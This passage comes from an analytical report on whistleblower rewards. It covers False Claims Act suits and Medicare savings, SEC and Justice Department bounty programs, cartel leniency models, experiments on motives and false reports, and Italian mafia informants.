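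The first row concerns "outlier payments", the extra money Medicare pays hospitals for patients whose care costs far more than usual. In November 2002, whistleblowers sued Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain, for manipulating its cost reports to collect more of these payments. Medicare was then spending around $500 million a month on them across all hospitals. That figure fell by more than half after the suit, so other hospitals must have changed their billing too. But soon after the suit, Medicare also changed the formula that hospitals had been exploiting. The suit may have helped bring about that change and so deserve some credit for it, but the new formula would have saved money even if no hospital feared whistleblowers.

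The estimate also depends on how fast outlier payments and the other suspect spending would have grown. If spending had stayed flat without the suits, the total saving would be $5.56 billion. If it had continued along its earlier trend, the saving would be $13.7 billion. Another version of the main method, which removes changes common to all the spending in a given month, gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements, so these suits and the policy changes around them probably saved Medicare more than the suits recovered.

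The Botox result shows that a large settlement does not necessarily deter anything. Whistleblowers accused Allergan, the manufacturer, of promoting Botox for headaches, a use regulators had not approved. About two months after Allergan settled, regulators approved the drug for migraines, and spending kept rising.

These were among the largest successful cases, so the ratio of savings to settlements may not hold for ordinary ones. Leder-Luis measured what particular suits achieved under the existing law and did not compare outcomes with and without the Act. He also did not count any deterrence of other kinds of fraud, which would make the true benefit larger.

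### Weak suits, late suits and the Constitution

Critics say that bounties encourage weak suits, and nearly two-thirds of health care suits end without a recovery. The number of successful suits has held steady at about 75 a year since 1995, while the number of dismissed suits has kept growing. A dismissal doesn't prove that a suit was baseless, since relators also abandon good cases that cost too much to pursue. The cost to the public seems modest. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies spent at most $108.5 million on health care qui tam suits in 2018, or under $250,000 for each suit filed that year. This excludes defendants' spending, for which there are no reliable figures.

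The government can also have a suit it considers weak dismissed, and under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling judges must allow this in "all but the most exceptional cases". Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company running test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and then sued over alleged violations in the trials. The government first declined to join the suit but later stepped in to have it dismissed, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. This power addresses much of the complaint about weak suits, but it also lets officials stop a suit partly because it conflicts with their policy.

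The reward can also encourage delay, because it is a share of past losses and a relator who waits while the fraud continues can collect more. Suppose a fraud has run for 12 months at a constant rate. Waiting one more month raises the reward by a twelfth, so it pays only if the chance of another relator filing that month is below about 8%. After three years, the chance would have to be below 3%. The first-to-file bar therefore works well against delay when several people know about the fraud, but does little when only one employee knows. Leder-Luis points out a related problem with frauds that take a little money every month for decades. Stopping one early would save a great deal, but the losses by then may be too small for anyone to sue.

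The most serious threat to the Act is constitutional. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to increase the payments they received. The government declined to join the case, so she litigated alone for years. In 2024 a district court dismissed it, ruling that a relator who enforces federal law is an "officer of the United States" and must be appointed by the President or someone with delegated power.

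On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, overturned that decision. Judge Branch (2026) explained in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that an officer must hold a continuing position. A relator does not, because the role lasts for one case, pays only if the case succeeds, and cannot pass to a replacement. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

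The dispute continues because the court sent two other arguments back to the district court. The first is that the Constitution gives executive power only to the President, not to relators. The second is that the President has too little control over relators to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The government's power to dismiss suits is a good answer to the second argument but a weaker answer to the first. Janssen has raised similar arguments in its appeal, which the Third Circuit heard on March 18, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Third Circuit Considers Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Challenges were still pending there and in the Fifth Circuit in September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Three Supreme Court justices have said they are open to considering the question.

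If courts ruled that private relators cannot sue in the government's name, the government could still pay people for information and bring the cases itself, as the SEC does.

### Accomplices and witnesses

The Act's terms suit uninvolved witnesses better than conspirators, though Senator Howard expected it to turn conspirators against one another. The U.S. Code's *Civil actions for false claims* limits rewards for people who planned the fraud or are convicted over it, but someone who played a lesser part and escapes conviction can still collect the usual share. However, suing doesn't give anyone immunity from prosecution. The Act also makes people liable for conspiring to defraud the government, so an accomplice who sues may be providing evidence of their own liability.

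In the worked example's two-firm cartel, a firm that undercuts its partner and keeps quiet expects fines worth about 85. If it could instead report the cartel for 30% of its partner's fine of 200, but without immunity, it would receive 60 and pay its own fine of 200. Its net cost would be 140, so it would do better to stay silent. The share would have to exceed about 57% to make reporting worthwhile. A 30% reward without immunity therefore leaves the tolerance for suspicion at 66%, the same as under fines alone, while leniency without a reward cuts it to 45%.

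That calculation applies to equal partners. A billing clerk who entered false codes on a manager's orders has also taken part, but may face little risk of punishment and could collect a share of everything the company owes. The Act can give accomplices like this clerk, whose own liability is small compared with the fraud, a reason to report it.

There is no good count of how many relators took part in the frauds they reported. Leder-Luis says they are often health care workers, such as hospital employees, and the U.S. Senate (1986) committee report said the bill aimed to encourage "any individual knowing of Government fraud" to come forward. Some relators are not insiders. The TAF Coalition says the Justice Department seems to attribute much of the recent growth in filings to "data miners", who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. The record number of suits in 2025 is therefore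 weak evidence that more insiders are reporting fraud.

The Medicare results are good evidence that money can bring out witnesses and that their suits can change an industry's behavior. They are much weaker evidence on whether money can break the trust between committed conspirators, which is what the cartel experiments tested. Witnesses can still make a conspiracy harder to run, because every extra person who sees the evidence might report it. If ten employees each independently had a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is 40%. With 50 employees, it is 92%. An organizer who understands this will tell fewer people and divide the work so that none of them sees much, which leaves the evidence with the partners who have the most to lose by reporting it.

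## SEC bounties and the new rewards for reporting cartels

A whistleblower can send the SEC a tip without suing anyone. The agency decides whether to investigate, and if its case succeeds, it pays the whistleblower a share of the money it collects. This costs the whistleblower less than a qui tam suit. But a qui tam relator can continue the suit if the government declines to join, while an SEC whistleblower can do little if the agency never reads the tip.

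### From a tip to a payment

The SEC strictly interprets the requirements that a tip be voluntary and original and lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. A tip is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the person about the subject. It is original only if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis. It leads to a case only if enforcement staff receive and use it, so someone who tells only an employer or a journalist gets nothing. People can file anonymously through a lawyer, according to *DOJ's Much Anticipated Corporate Whistleblower Pilot Program Is Off to the Races*, an article about a similar Justice Department program.

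When a case ends with sanctions above the threshold, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed can apply for an award. The award is 10 to 30% of the money collected, and several whistleblowers may have to share it. If a company owes $20 million but pays only $5 million, the award is between $500,000 and $1.5 million. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money yet.

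The percentage is often predictable. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that whistleblowers should get the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million, which means the SEC has collected up to about $16.7 million. The presumption doesn't apply to whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with the company's own reporting system. In larger cases the SEC weighs how significant the information was and how much the person helped. For most whistleblowers, then, the main uncertainty is whether they will get an award at all.

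A participant in the fraud can receive an award, though it may be reduced, unless they have been convicted of a related crime. When calculating the award, the SEC excludes any money the whistleblower must pay, as well as any money a company must pay because of conduct the whistleblower directed. An award doesn't provide immunity, so the SEC can still take action against the whistleblower, and prosecutors can still bring charges. The awards therefore appeal more to minor participants than to equal partners, as they do under the False Claims Act.

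### Is the reward too uncertain?

The amount the SEC awards has swung widely. The 2023 figures below come from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), the 2024 figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2026 figures from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awarded | Average per person |
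|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The averages make a typical award look larger than it is. Of the first $88 million the SEC awarded in fiscal 2026, three people got $77 million. Fourteen others got less than $500,000 each.

Awards were just as uneven within fiscal 2026. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided from October to December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Only once before since 2016 had it granted no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year. A federal shutdown took up almost half of that quarter and may be part of the reason. During a shutdown the SEC still accepts award applications but is otherwise mostly closed, according to its *Whistleblower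 Actions During Government Shutdown*. By August 10 it had made awards to 27 people. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, reported that it made awards to about 38 more in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year and issued 14 award orders between September 22 and 30 alone.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15% of those who got a final decision received an award. The denials include hopeless claims, and the SEC permanently barred five people from the program for filing frivolous ones. Someone with strong evidence must have had better odds than 15%, but would have struggled to estimate how much better.

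Suppose a whistleblower expects reporting to cost $300,000 in lost pay. A possible award of $2 million justifies that loss only if the chance of receiving it is above 15%. If the award will take five years to arrive and the whistleblower discounts future money at 10% a year, the chance has to be above 24%. A long wait can therefore discourage people as much as stricter SEC standards for granting awards, and both will discourage people more if they can't afford to risk their pay.

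Tips to the SEC rose in fiscal 2025 even though the total awarded fell by three-quarters. The agency received about 27,000 tips, up from about 25,000 the year before. The same two people sent around 12,000 of the 2025 tips and over 14,000 of the previous year's, so everyone else's rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. Advocates for whistleblowers warn that fewer awards will mean fewer tips, but the figures do not show this yet.

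The total of 27,000 tips is weak reassurance, because people who reported in early 2025 would have known mostly about the generous years before. The total also counts a tip from an executive with internal documents the same as one from an investor who suspects a scam. Only 11% of tips in fiscal 2025 were about corporate disclosures and accounts, where insiders are likely to be most useful. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that it takes large awards to bring senior executives forward. That is plausible, since they have the most to lose, and a fall in their reports would barely change the total.

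Future awards also depend on how much the SEC collects from offenders, because each award is a percentage of that money. The SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and won about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, a continued decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even if whistleblowers' tips had led to all of those actions and the SEC collected every dollar, the awards would total between $110 million and $330 million. The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by such figures, but lower collections still reduce what whistleblowers can receive.

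The Justice Department (2026) presents its new Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which rewards tips on criminal fraud, as a remedy for this kind of uncertainty. The program pays $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges, instead of waiting for the end of the case and any appeals, and the tipster can still qualify for a larger reward later. To someone indifferent to risk, a certain $30,000 is worth as much as a 3% chance of $1 million, so the early payment could easily be the more valuable part of the offer. But it is too small to make up for a lost career and will probably appeal most to people who risk little by reporting.

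### Evidence that the SEC's bounty works

Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. In cases with a whistleblower, penalties were higher, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators started proceedings sooner.

Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. Most of the cases also date from before the SEC offered a bounty. The study is therefore good evidence that insiders' information helps regulators, but it doesn't show that paying for that information brings in more of it.

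Berger and Lee (2022) came closer to testing the bounty's effect in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include fraud by companies in which the state's pension funds had invested. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for those companies than for others. After it passed, accounting fraud became less likely at the other companies relative to those that had already faced a bounty.

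The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups at once, such as the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, but not the effect of differences between companies that attract state pension funds and companies that don't. If the bounty helped regulators catch more fraud, that alone should have raised the recorded amount at the newly exposed companies, so a fall suggests that the bounty deterred fraud.

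### Money as well as immunity for reporting a cartel

The Antitrust Division had offered informants immunity for decades, but not money. Linklaters' *The Check Is in the Mail* explains that no statute lets the Division pay informants, so it relies on the Postal Service's power to pay them part of the penalties for offenses that affect the Postal Service. The Justice Department announced the joint program on July 8, 2025.

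An informant has to describe a violation that affects the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. Morgan Lewis concludes from the first award that any use of the mail to carry out the conspiracy is enough. That would cover many cartels, though perhaps not one whose members communicated only by phone and messaging apps.

The criminal fine must be at least $1 million, and the reward is normally 15 to 30% of the fine recovered. The program bars the leaders of a cartel but not everyone who took part. Unlike American leniency, it does not strictly limit rewards to the first person to report, according to King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), whose author helped launch the program as a Division official. Several people can share a reward. The information must be new to the Division, even if the Division already knows about the cartel. An employee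 could earn a reward by explaining the coded language in emails that investigators already hold. Employees lose their chance if they wait until they receive a subpoena of their own.

Spagnolo advises giving the whole benefit to the first to report, but this leaves nobody else with a reason to help once somebody has reported. The Division now uses immunity to encourage conspirators to report first and monetary rewards to keep evidence coming afterward. This seems sensible, since convicting a cartel usually takes more than one witness.

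Immunity and rewards also strengthen each other. In the worked example, a 30% reward alone left a conspirator's tolerance for suspicion unchanged, and immunity alone cut it to 45%. Offering both to the first conspirator to report would cut it to about 34%, because the reward becomes tempting once the informant has no fine to pay.

That example treats each firm as one person, but a bounty could have a much larger effect on an employee. If a cartel's members pay $100 million in fines, an informant could get $15 million to $30 million, probably more than a sales manager would earn in a lifetime. Most of the cartel's profit goes to shareholders, so the manager gives up relatively little by ending it. A modest bounty may therefore persuade an employee to report the cartel even if it wouldn't persuade a patient firm.

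Individuals used to have little reason to seek leniency without their employer, but King & Spalding notes that they can now seek immunity and a reward together. However, an individual can get leniency only if the Division does not yet know about the cartel. A guilty employee who comes forward later has to negotiate, and King & Spalding expects prosecutors to agree not to charge people who are useful to them. This prediction is plausible, but few firms sought leniency in the past when it was not guaranteed.

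Another Justice Department program, run by its Criminal Division, can pay a participant whose role was minimal, and it considers more culpable people for a non-prosecution agreement instead. This avoids enriching serious offenders, but it gives someone at the center of a conspiracy, who may have the best evidence, less reason to come forward than an offer of both money and non-prosecution would.

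### The first award

The Antitrust Division announced its first reward in January 2026, for information about rigged auctions of used cars. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes the scheme. EBLOCK, which runs an online auction platform for used vehicles, bought a rival platform in November 2020. The rival's employees were conspiring with a company that bought cars on the platform. The two sides agreed on the most that either would bid for particular vehicles, and the employees gave the company access to other buyers' confidential bids.

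The conspirators then relisted the cars they had bought and used fake bids to push up the price. They commissioned software that placed these bids automatically in the names of real dealerships, without the dealers' consent. They pooled and split the profits. The case involved the Postal Service because they had sent some of the paperwork by mail.

EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them as long as the company meets the agreement's terms. The informant got $1 million, which was effectively the maximum, since 30 percent of the fine is $984,000.

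According to Mondaq's *New DOJ Whistleblower Rewards Program Announces First Payment*, EBLOCK did not know about the scheme when it bought the company. It found out in January 2021 and tried to stop the scheme, but employees evaded its measures until February 2022. While a company tries and fails to end collusion, its own staff can collect evidence that they could later give the government for a reward. If EBLOCK had sought leniency as soon as it found out, it might have escaped the fine.

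The bid-rigging described in the charges ended more than three years before the reward program began. The case therefore shows that a bounty can bring out evidence of a conspiracy that has already ended, which may help to deter others. The charges don't support an FBI official's claim that the conspiracy would have gone on harming consumers if nobody had reported it. A Division official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports in the program's first eight months, but without figures it is impossible to tell how many concern real cartels.

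### Employees racing their employers

When the Division announced the award, the official Omeed Assefi warned companies that the race for leniency "is faster now", because employees have a reason to report first. Only one company or individual can get leniency for each conspiracy, so an employee who gets it can leave the employer exposed to prosecution. Even an employee who seeks only money may start an investigation, after which the company can apply for leniency only on stricter terms.

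The bounty may also persuade a company that trusts its partners to confess. In the earlier example based on Harrington's model, such a company stayed silent because a 10% chance of the full penalty was better than the certainty of paying 30% of it. Now suppose five of its employees know about the cartel, and each has an independent 6% chance of reporting it. If a report always leads to conviction, the company's chance of conviction rises to about 34%, so it should confess and pay the 30%.

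Getting a leniency marker protects a company and may also remove its employees' reason to report. A company that applies for leniency must cooperate fully, which in practice means producing its employees as witnesses. King & Spalding reads the reward program's terms to mean that those employees will then probably lose their chance of a reward, because they no longer come forward voluntarily, though the terms don't say so outright.

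An employee who discovers a cartel and tells the company's lawyers gives the company time to get a marker, which could cost the employee a large reward. One who then goes to the Division within 120 days of reporting internally keeps the date of the internal report, but it is unclear whether that would save the reward if the company obtained a marker in between. Going straight to the Division is therefore safer for an employee who wants the reward.

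Companies that confess before any investigation have usually learned of the cartel from their own staff, and a bounty could draw those reports to the government instead. The bounty would make companies that know about their cartels hurry to confess, but boards whose managers have kept a cartel secret would hear about it later, or first from the government. Nobody yet has the data to tell which effect is larger.

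The diversion would hurt companies that would have acted on a warning, but not necessarily their customers. An internal report helps customers only if the company stops the collusion, and EBLOCK tried to stop it for about a year without success. The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting by raising some awards for people who used it. In fiscal 2025, it did not have to cut any award because a whistleblower had interfered with internal reporting.

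### Rewards in Korea and Britain

South Korea and Britain began paying for cartel tips years before the United States did, but both capped the rewards at a fixed amount. Korea's cap was for a long time 3 billion won, roughly $2 million. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority raised its cap from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In the United States, an informant would normally receive at least $15 million if the tip led to a $100 million fine.

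Britain also aims its rewards mainly at people who were not directly involved in the cartel. It expects direct participants to seek immunity instead, though it may still pay someone who had a minor role. A reward capped at £250,000 might well persuade a purchasing manager who has noticed suspicious prices, but it is unlikely to tempt a sales director who helped fix them and may never work in the industry again.

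## Why insiders stay silent, and when reports are false

Even a reward large enough to replace a sales director's lost career may not buy a confession, because money is only part of what an insider has to weigh. Leder-Luis's condition for filing a qui tam suit, πsR > C, compares the expected reward with the cost of suing. A fuller condition for reporting is:

πB + M > P + K

B is the bounty, and π is the chance that the authority believes the report, acts on it and pays. M is the value the insider places on doing the right thing. P is the expected harm from retaliation, and K is how much the insider minds betraying colleagues and looking like a traitor. Nobody can measure M or K in dollars, but the formula helps explain why a large bounty can fail to persuade an insider to report and why some people report without a reward.

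### Thirty people who spoke

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for these motives in real cases. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as whom the whistleblower told first and what happened afterwards. They left fields blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges.

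At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least 33% had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Whistleblowers have an interest in claiming noble motives, so Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case. Kesselheim and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. They stood to receive a share of any money recovered, yet their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

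The 30 whistleblowers had good reason to hesitate. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal, and reporting damaged the careers of about half. Four received death threats. Before reporting, at least 43% feared retaliation, at least 47% risked losing standing with the people around them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Half first told someone inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Between a fifth and a third had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves.

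Beri and Baker want governments to set up an office that takes reports about AI companies. They recommend that it pay whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, probably more than the SEC's 10 to 30%, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers. They also favor a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face violence, anonymous reporting, enough staff to read the tips, and advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. The 30 cases directly support protecting whistleblowers, but they are much weaker evidence for bounties, since only four of the whistleblowers used a legal channel that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely mostly on other research to support bounties.

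A sample of people who spoke can't show what made them speak. If 87% of the colleagues who kept quiet also had moral objections, conscience would not explain why some spoke and others didn't. Fear is probably more common among insiders than these figures suggest, because people who stayed silent out of fear are missing from the sample. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about silent colleagues, but the information was too sparse to publish.

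The lists also favor famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. With 30 cases, even a random sample would give the retaliation figure a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Does money crowd out conscience?

If most whistleblowers act partly on principle, paying them could backfire by making a moral act feel mercenary. Psychologists call this crowding out, and in the formula it means that offering B reduces M.

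Suppose an employee values acting on conscience at $50,000 and expects reporting to cost $40,000, so the employee would report without a reward. If the offer of a bounty cuts the value of acting on conscience to $20,000, the employee will report only if the expected bounty exceeds $20,000. A small bounty would therefore prevent a report that the employee would have made with no bounty or a large one.

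In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared four ways a law can encourage reporting: paying people who report, protecting them, making reporting a duty, and penalizing silence. They ran a series of experimental surveys on a representative panel of over 2,000 employees. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports a later experiment in which financial incentives could also discourage reporting in certain contexts.

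Surveys of this kind measure what people think they would do, and few people like to say that they would inform on a colleague for money. Feldman and Lobel found signs of a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think one's own motives purer than other people's. Their results show that crowding out is a real risk, but it is probably smaller than the results suggest.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, used real money instead. They recruited 471 people in Santa Barbara, California, and assigned some to firms of one manager and two employees and others to play members of the public. Each firm first did team tasks to build loyalty. The manager could then choose to break the law. Doing so would double a fund the firm would share, but cost each of six members of the public $1.

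Before learning what the manager had done, each employee had to say whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half the versions, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, a net gain of $2.50. The researchers varied whether members of the public knew that the crime cost them money and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

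| Did the public know of the harm? | Could the public judge the whistleblower? | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. Butler and colleagues had expected the reward to weaken the effect of public approval, since people might look down on a paid informer. Instead, when the public knew of the harm, letting people judge the informer increased reporting only if there was also a reward.

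The exception is the row where the public knew of the harm but could not respond. There, five of 22 employees would report without a reward and five of 24 with one. Butler and colleagues suggest that the reward may have displaced a moral motive that was stronger when the victims knew what had happened to them. They did not design the experiment to test this, and with so few people the result could be due to chance.

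Loyalty mattered too. Employees who had gained more from their teammates' work in the early tasks were less willing to report, although they had known them for less than 90 minutes. Loyalty between real colleagues should be much stronger.

Other experiments mostly support rewards. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards increased reporting, as did fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report. In Breuer's experiment on tax evasion, which Butler and colleagues cite, larger rewards produced more reports, with little sign of crowding out. A small payment for reporting an obvious and serious harm may well discourage reports, but the largest American bounties are worth many years' pay, and at that size they probably attract more people than they put off.

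### Invented and exaggerated reports

Paying rewards for convictions also tempts people to make false reports. An employee could invent a fraud or, more plausibly, describe an honest billing mistake as deliberate.

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model an employee who knows whether a firm has broken the law and decides whether to accuse it. The court makes mistakes. It convicts an innocent firm with probability w and acquits a guilty one with probability m. The employee receives the bounty, B, if the court convicts, pays a penalty, f, if it acquits, and suffers retaliation, P, either way. A true accusation is worth making if:

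(1 − m)B − mf − P > 0

A false one is worth making if:

wB − (1 − w)f − P > 0

The bounty therefore has to be large enough to meet the condition for true accusations but too small to meet the one for false accusations. The table shows the range of bounties that does both, using invented figures. Retaliation costs the employee $200,000, and the penalty is $500,000 except where the table shows no penalty.

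| Court | True reports pay if the bounty exceeds | False reports pay if the bounty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Convicts 10% of innocent firms, acquits 30% of guilty ones | $500,000 | $6.5 million |
| Same court, no penalty for losing | $286,000 | $2 million |
| Stricter standard of proof: convicts 3%, acquits 45% | $773,000 | $22.8 million |
| Less accurate court: convicts 40%, acquits 40% | $667,000 | $1.25 million |

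Penalties and stricter standards of proof discourage liars, but honest employees then need a larger bounty because they might lose in court. Greater accuracy in court is the only change that both discourages liars and reduces the bounty honest employees need. Buccirossi and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that only better courts have an unambiguously good effect.

It also helps to punish employees for lying rather than for losing a case. In a fuller version of the model, an employee whose accusation fails pays the penalty only if a second court finds that they made it up. If that court makes mistakes as often as the court in the top row, an honest employee needs a bounty of only about $307,000 to report, and lying is still unprofitable unless the bounty exceeds $5.15 million.

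False reports harm the people accused and weaken deterrence. Suppose the fine is $10 million and the court is the inaccurate one in the bottom row. If employees accuse only guilty firms, obeying the law saves a firm $6 million in expected fines. If employees accuse every firm, it saves only $2 million, because an innocent firm now has a 40% chance of conviction.

Buccirossi and colleagues think large bounties need to be paired with criminal penalties for fabricated reports, because few employees could pay a fine that matched a multimillion-dollar bounty. They advise against bounties altogether where courts are unreliable and protection from retaliation is weak.

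In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, insiders may also stay silent because their employer pays them to. A guilty firm with a 70% chance of a $10 million fine would pay up to $7 million to prevent a report. A bounty of 30% of the fine is worth only $2.1 million to the employee, given the chance of acquittal. The researchers therefore oppose making employees report internally first, because guilty managers would then know whom to buy off.

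There is less evidence on how common false reports are. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2018) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of real misconduct. But it also led to meritless claims, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate and limited the gain in deterrence. Buccirossi and colleagues object that the theory behind this experiment omits punishment for false claims.

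American agencies that pay bounties report few problems with fabricated tips. They have an interest in defending their programs, but they pay only when a case succeeds, so most false tips earn nothing. Staff still have to spend time reading them, and AI-written reports could add to that time. Critics cited by Beri and Baker think the SEC's 30 to 50 staff are already too few to handle tens of thousands of tips a year.

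### Informing on the Mafia

The Italian mafias are the hardest test of whether the state can get insiders to inform by offering leniency or rewards, because their members follow a code of silence and may kill those who break it. In 1969 Italy tried 64 people from the Sicilian town of Corleone over a feud that had caused more than 50 murders. No insider testified, someone tampered with the evidence, and the court acquitted everyone.

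*Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes how this changed. In the 1980s a senior mafioso, Tommaso Buscetta, explained to prosecutors how the Sicilian Mafia worked. His evidence was central to a trial in Palermo that ended in 1987 with the conviction of 360 of 474 defendants, and he received a new identity in the United States. Few others followed him until 1991, when Italy offered shorter sentences to members who gave useful evidence, offered protection to those endangered by giving it, and increased the penalties for members who stayed loyal. Over a thousand members have since cooperated.

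In a simplified calculation based on the model of Acconcia and colleagues, a gangster weighs the shorter sentence he would get for informing against his chance of avoiding conviction and his fear of revenge. Suppose he faces 20 years in prison, or five if he informs. If he expects a 50% chance of conviction without his own testimony, staying silent means ten years in prison on average, so he should talk unless he fears revenge more than five extra years in prison. If he puts the chance at 20%, staying silent means only four years on average, and he should keep quiet even if revenge were impossible.

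The Italian records fit this reasoning. Mafiosi rarely cooperated before they were under investigation. In the ten judicial districts with the strongest mafia presence, fewer of them came forward between 2000 and 2007 when courts acquitted a larger share of mafia defendants. Part of this link could exist because having fewer informants leads to more acquittals, but the link remained when Acconcia and colleagues tried to account for this.

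Mafia murders fell from 719 in 1991 to 119 in 2007, a drop of 83%. Murders are a better measure than convictions because the police learn of almost all of them. Crimes with little connection to the mafias, such as bank robbery, did not fall in the same way. The ratio of prosecutions to cases reported by the police also rose much faster for mafia membership than for ordinary criminal gangs.

Leniency probably explains some of the drop in murders, but nobody can say how much. Murders had peaked in 1991, so they might have fallen anyway. Acconcia and colleagues doubt that the end of a single gang war explains the drop, since the same pattern appeared in four provinces with different mafias. But they acknowledge that Italy may have shifted police and prosecutors to mafia cases at about the same time. The figures also don't distinguish the effect of shorter sentences from that of witness protection,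 because both began in 1991.

The offer worked worst where family ties were strongest. At the end of 2008, the protection program included 833 former accomplices. About a third had informed on the Sicilian Mafia and another third on the Camorra, the mafia around Naples. Only 95 came from the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, which is very large relative to the region's population and recruits mainly among blood relatives. Some of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina, also refused to cooperate despite several life sentences. Acconcia and colleagues conclude that members of close-knit groups need to be offered larger sentence reductions or even cash.

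A recruit who knows he can later trade evidence for a short sentence takes less risk by joining a conspiracy, so a boss can hire him for less. In one model, some leniency is always worthwhile, but too much makes crime cheaper to organize.

Protecting informants may not be enough if the organization can reach their family. After Santino Di Matteo began cooperating, the Mafia kidnapped his son Giuseppe, strangled him and dissolved his body in acid. Thirty years later, according to La Repubblica (2023), judges wrote that Di Matteo was still withholding some of what he knew about officials' links to the bombing that killed the prosecutor Paolo Borsellino, because he feared for himself and his relatives. Di Matteo called the judges' claim fantasy.

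The Borsellino case also shows how badly a false informant can mislead the courts. A bomb killed Borsellino and five police officers in Palermo in 1992. Vincenzo Scarantino claimed to have taken part, and his account stood for 17 years, according to an inquiry by Sicily's regional parliament. His false accusations held up through several trials, until another mafioso, Gaspare Spatuzza, confessed to the bombing and described how it had really happened. Seven wrongly convicted people then left prison, BlogSicilia reported.

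Penalties for lying came late and unevenly. In 2019 an appeals court upheld ten-year sentences for two other false informants, but the time limit had run out on the case against Scarantino (ANSA, 2019). In 2024 another appeals court was convinced that police officers had misdirected the investigation, but it was too late to convict them either (La Repubblica's *Depistaggio via D'Amelio, niente condanne*, 2024). The model of Buccirossi and colleagues assumes that the informant alone decides whether to lie. When investigators want a particular story, threatening the informant with punishment is a weak safeguard, and courts need evidence that comes from neither the informant nor the investigators.

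### When people come forward

The evidence supports five conditions that make insiders more likely to report, though some of it is much stronger than the rest.

- They expect the authority to act. Doubt about this was common even among the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, and mafiosi cooperated less where acquittals were more frequent.
- They have protection from retaliation. It increased reporting in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, while the Italian evidence can't isolate its effect.
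- The reward outweighs what they lose. Money usually increased reporting in the laboratory, but Feldman and Lobel found that it can also reduce it.
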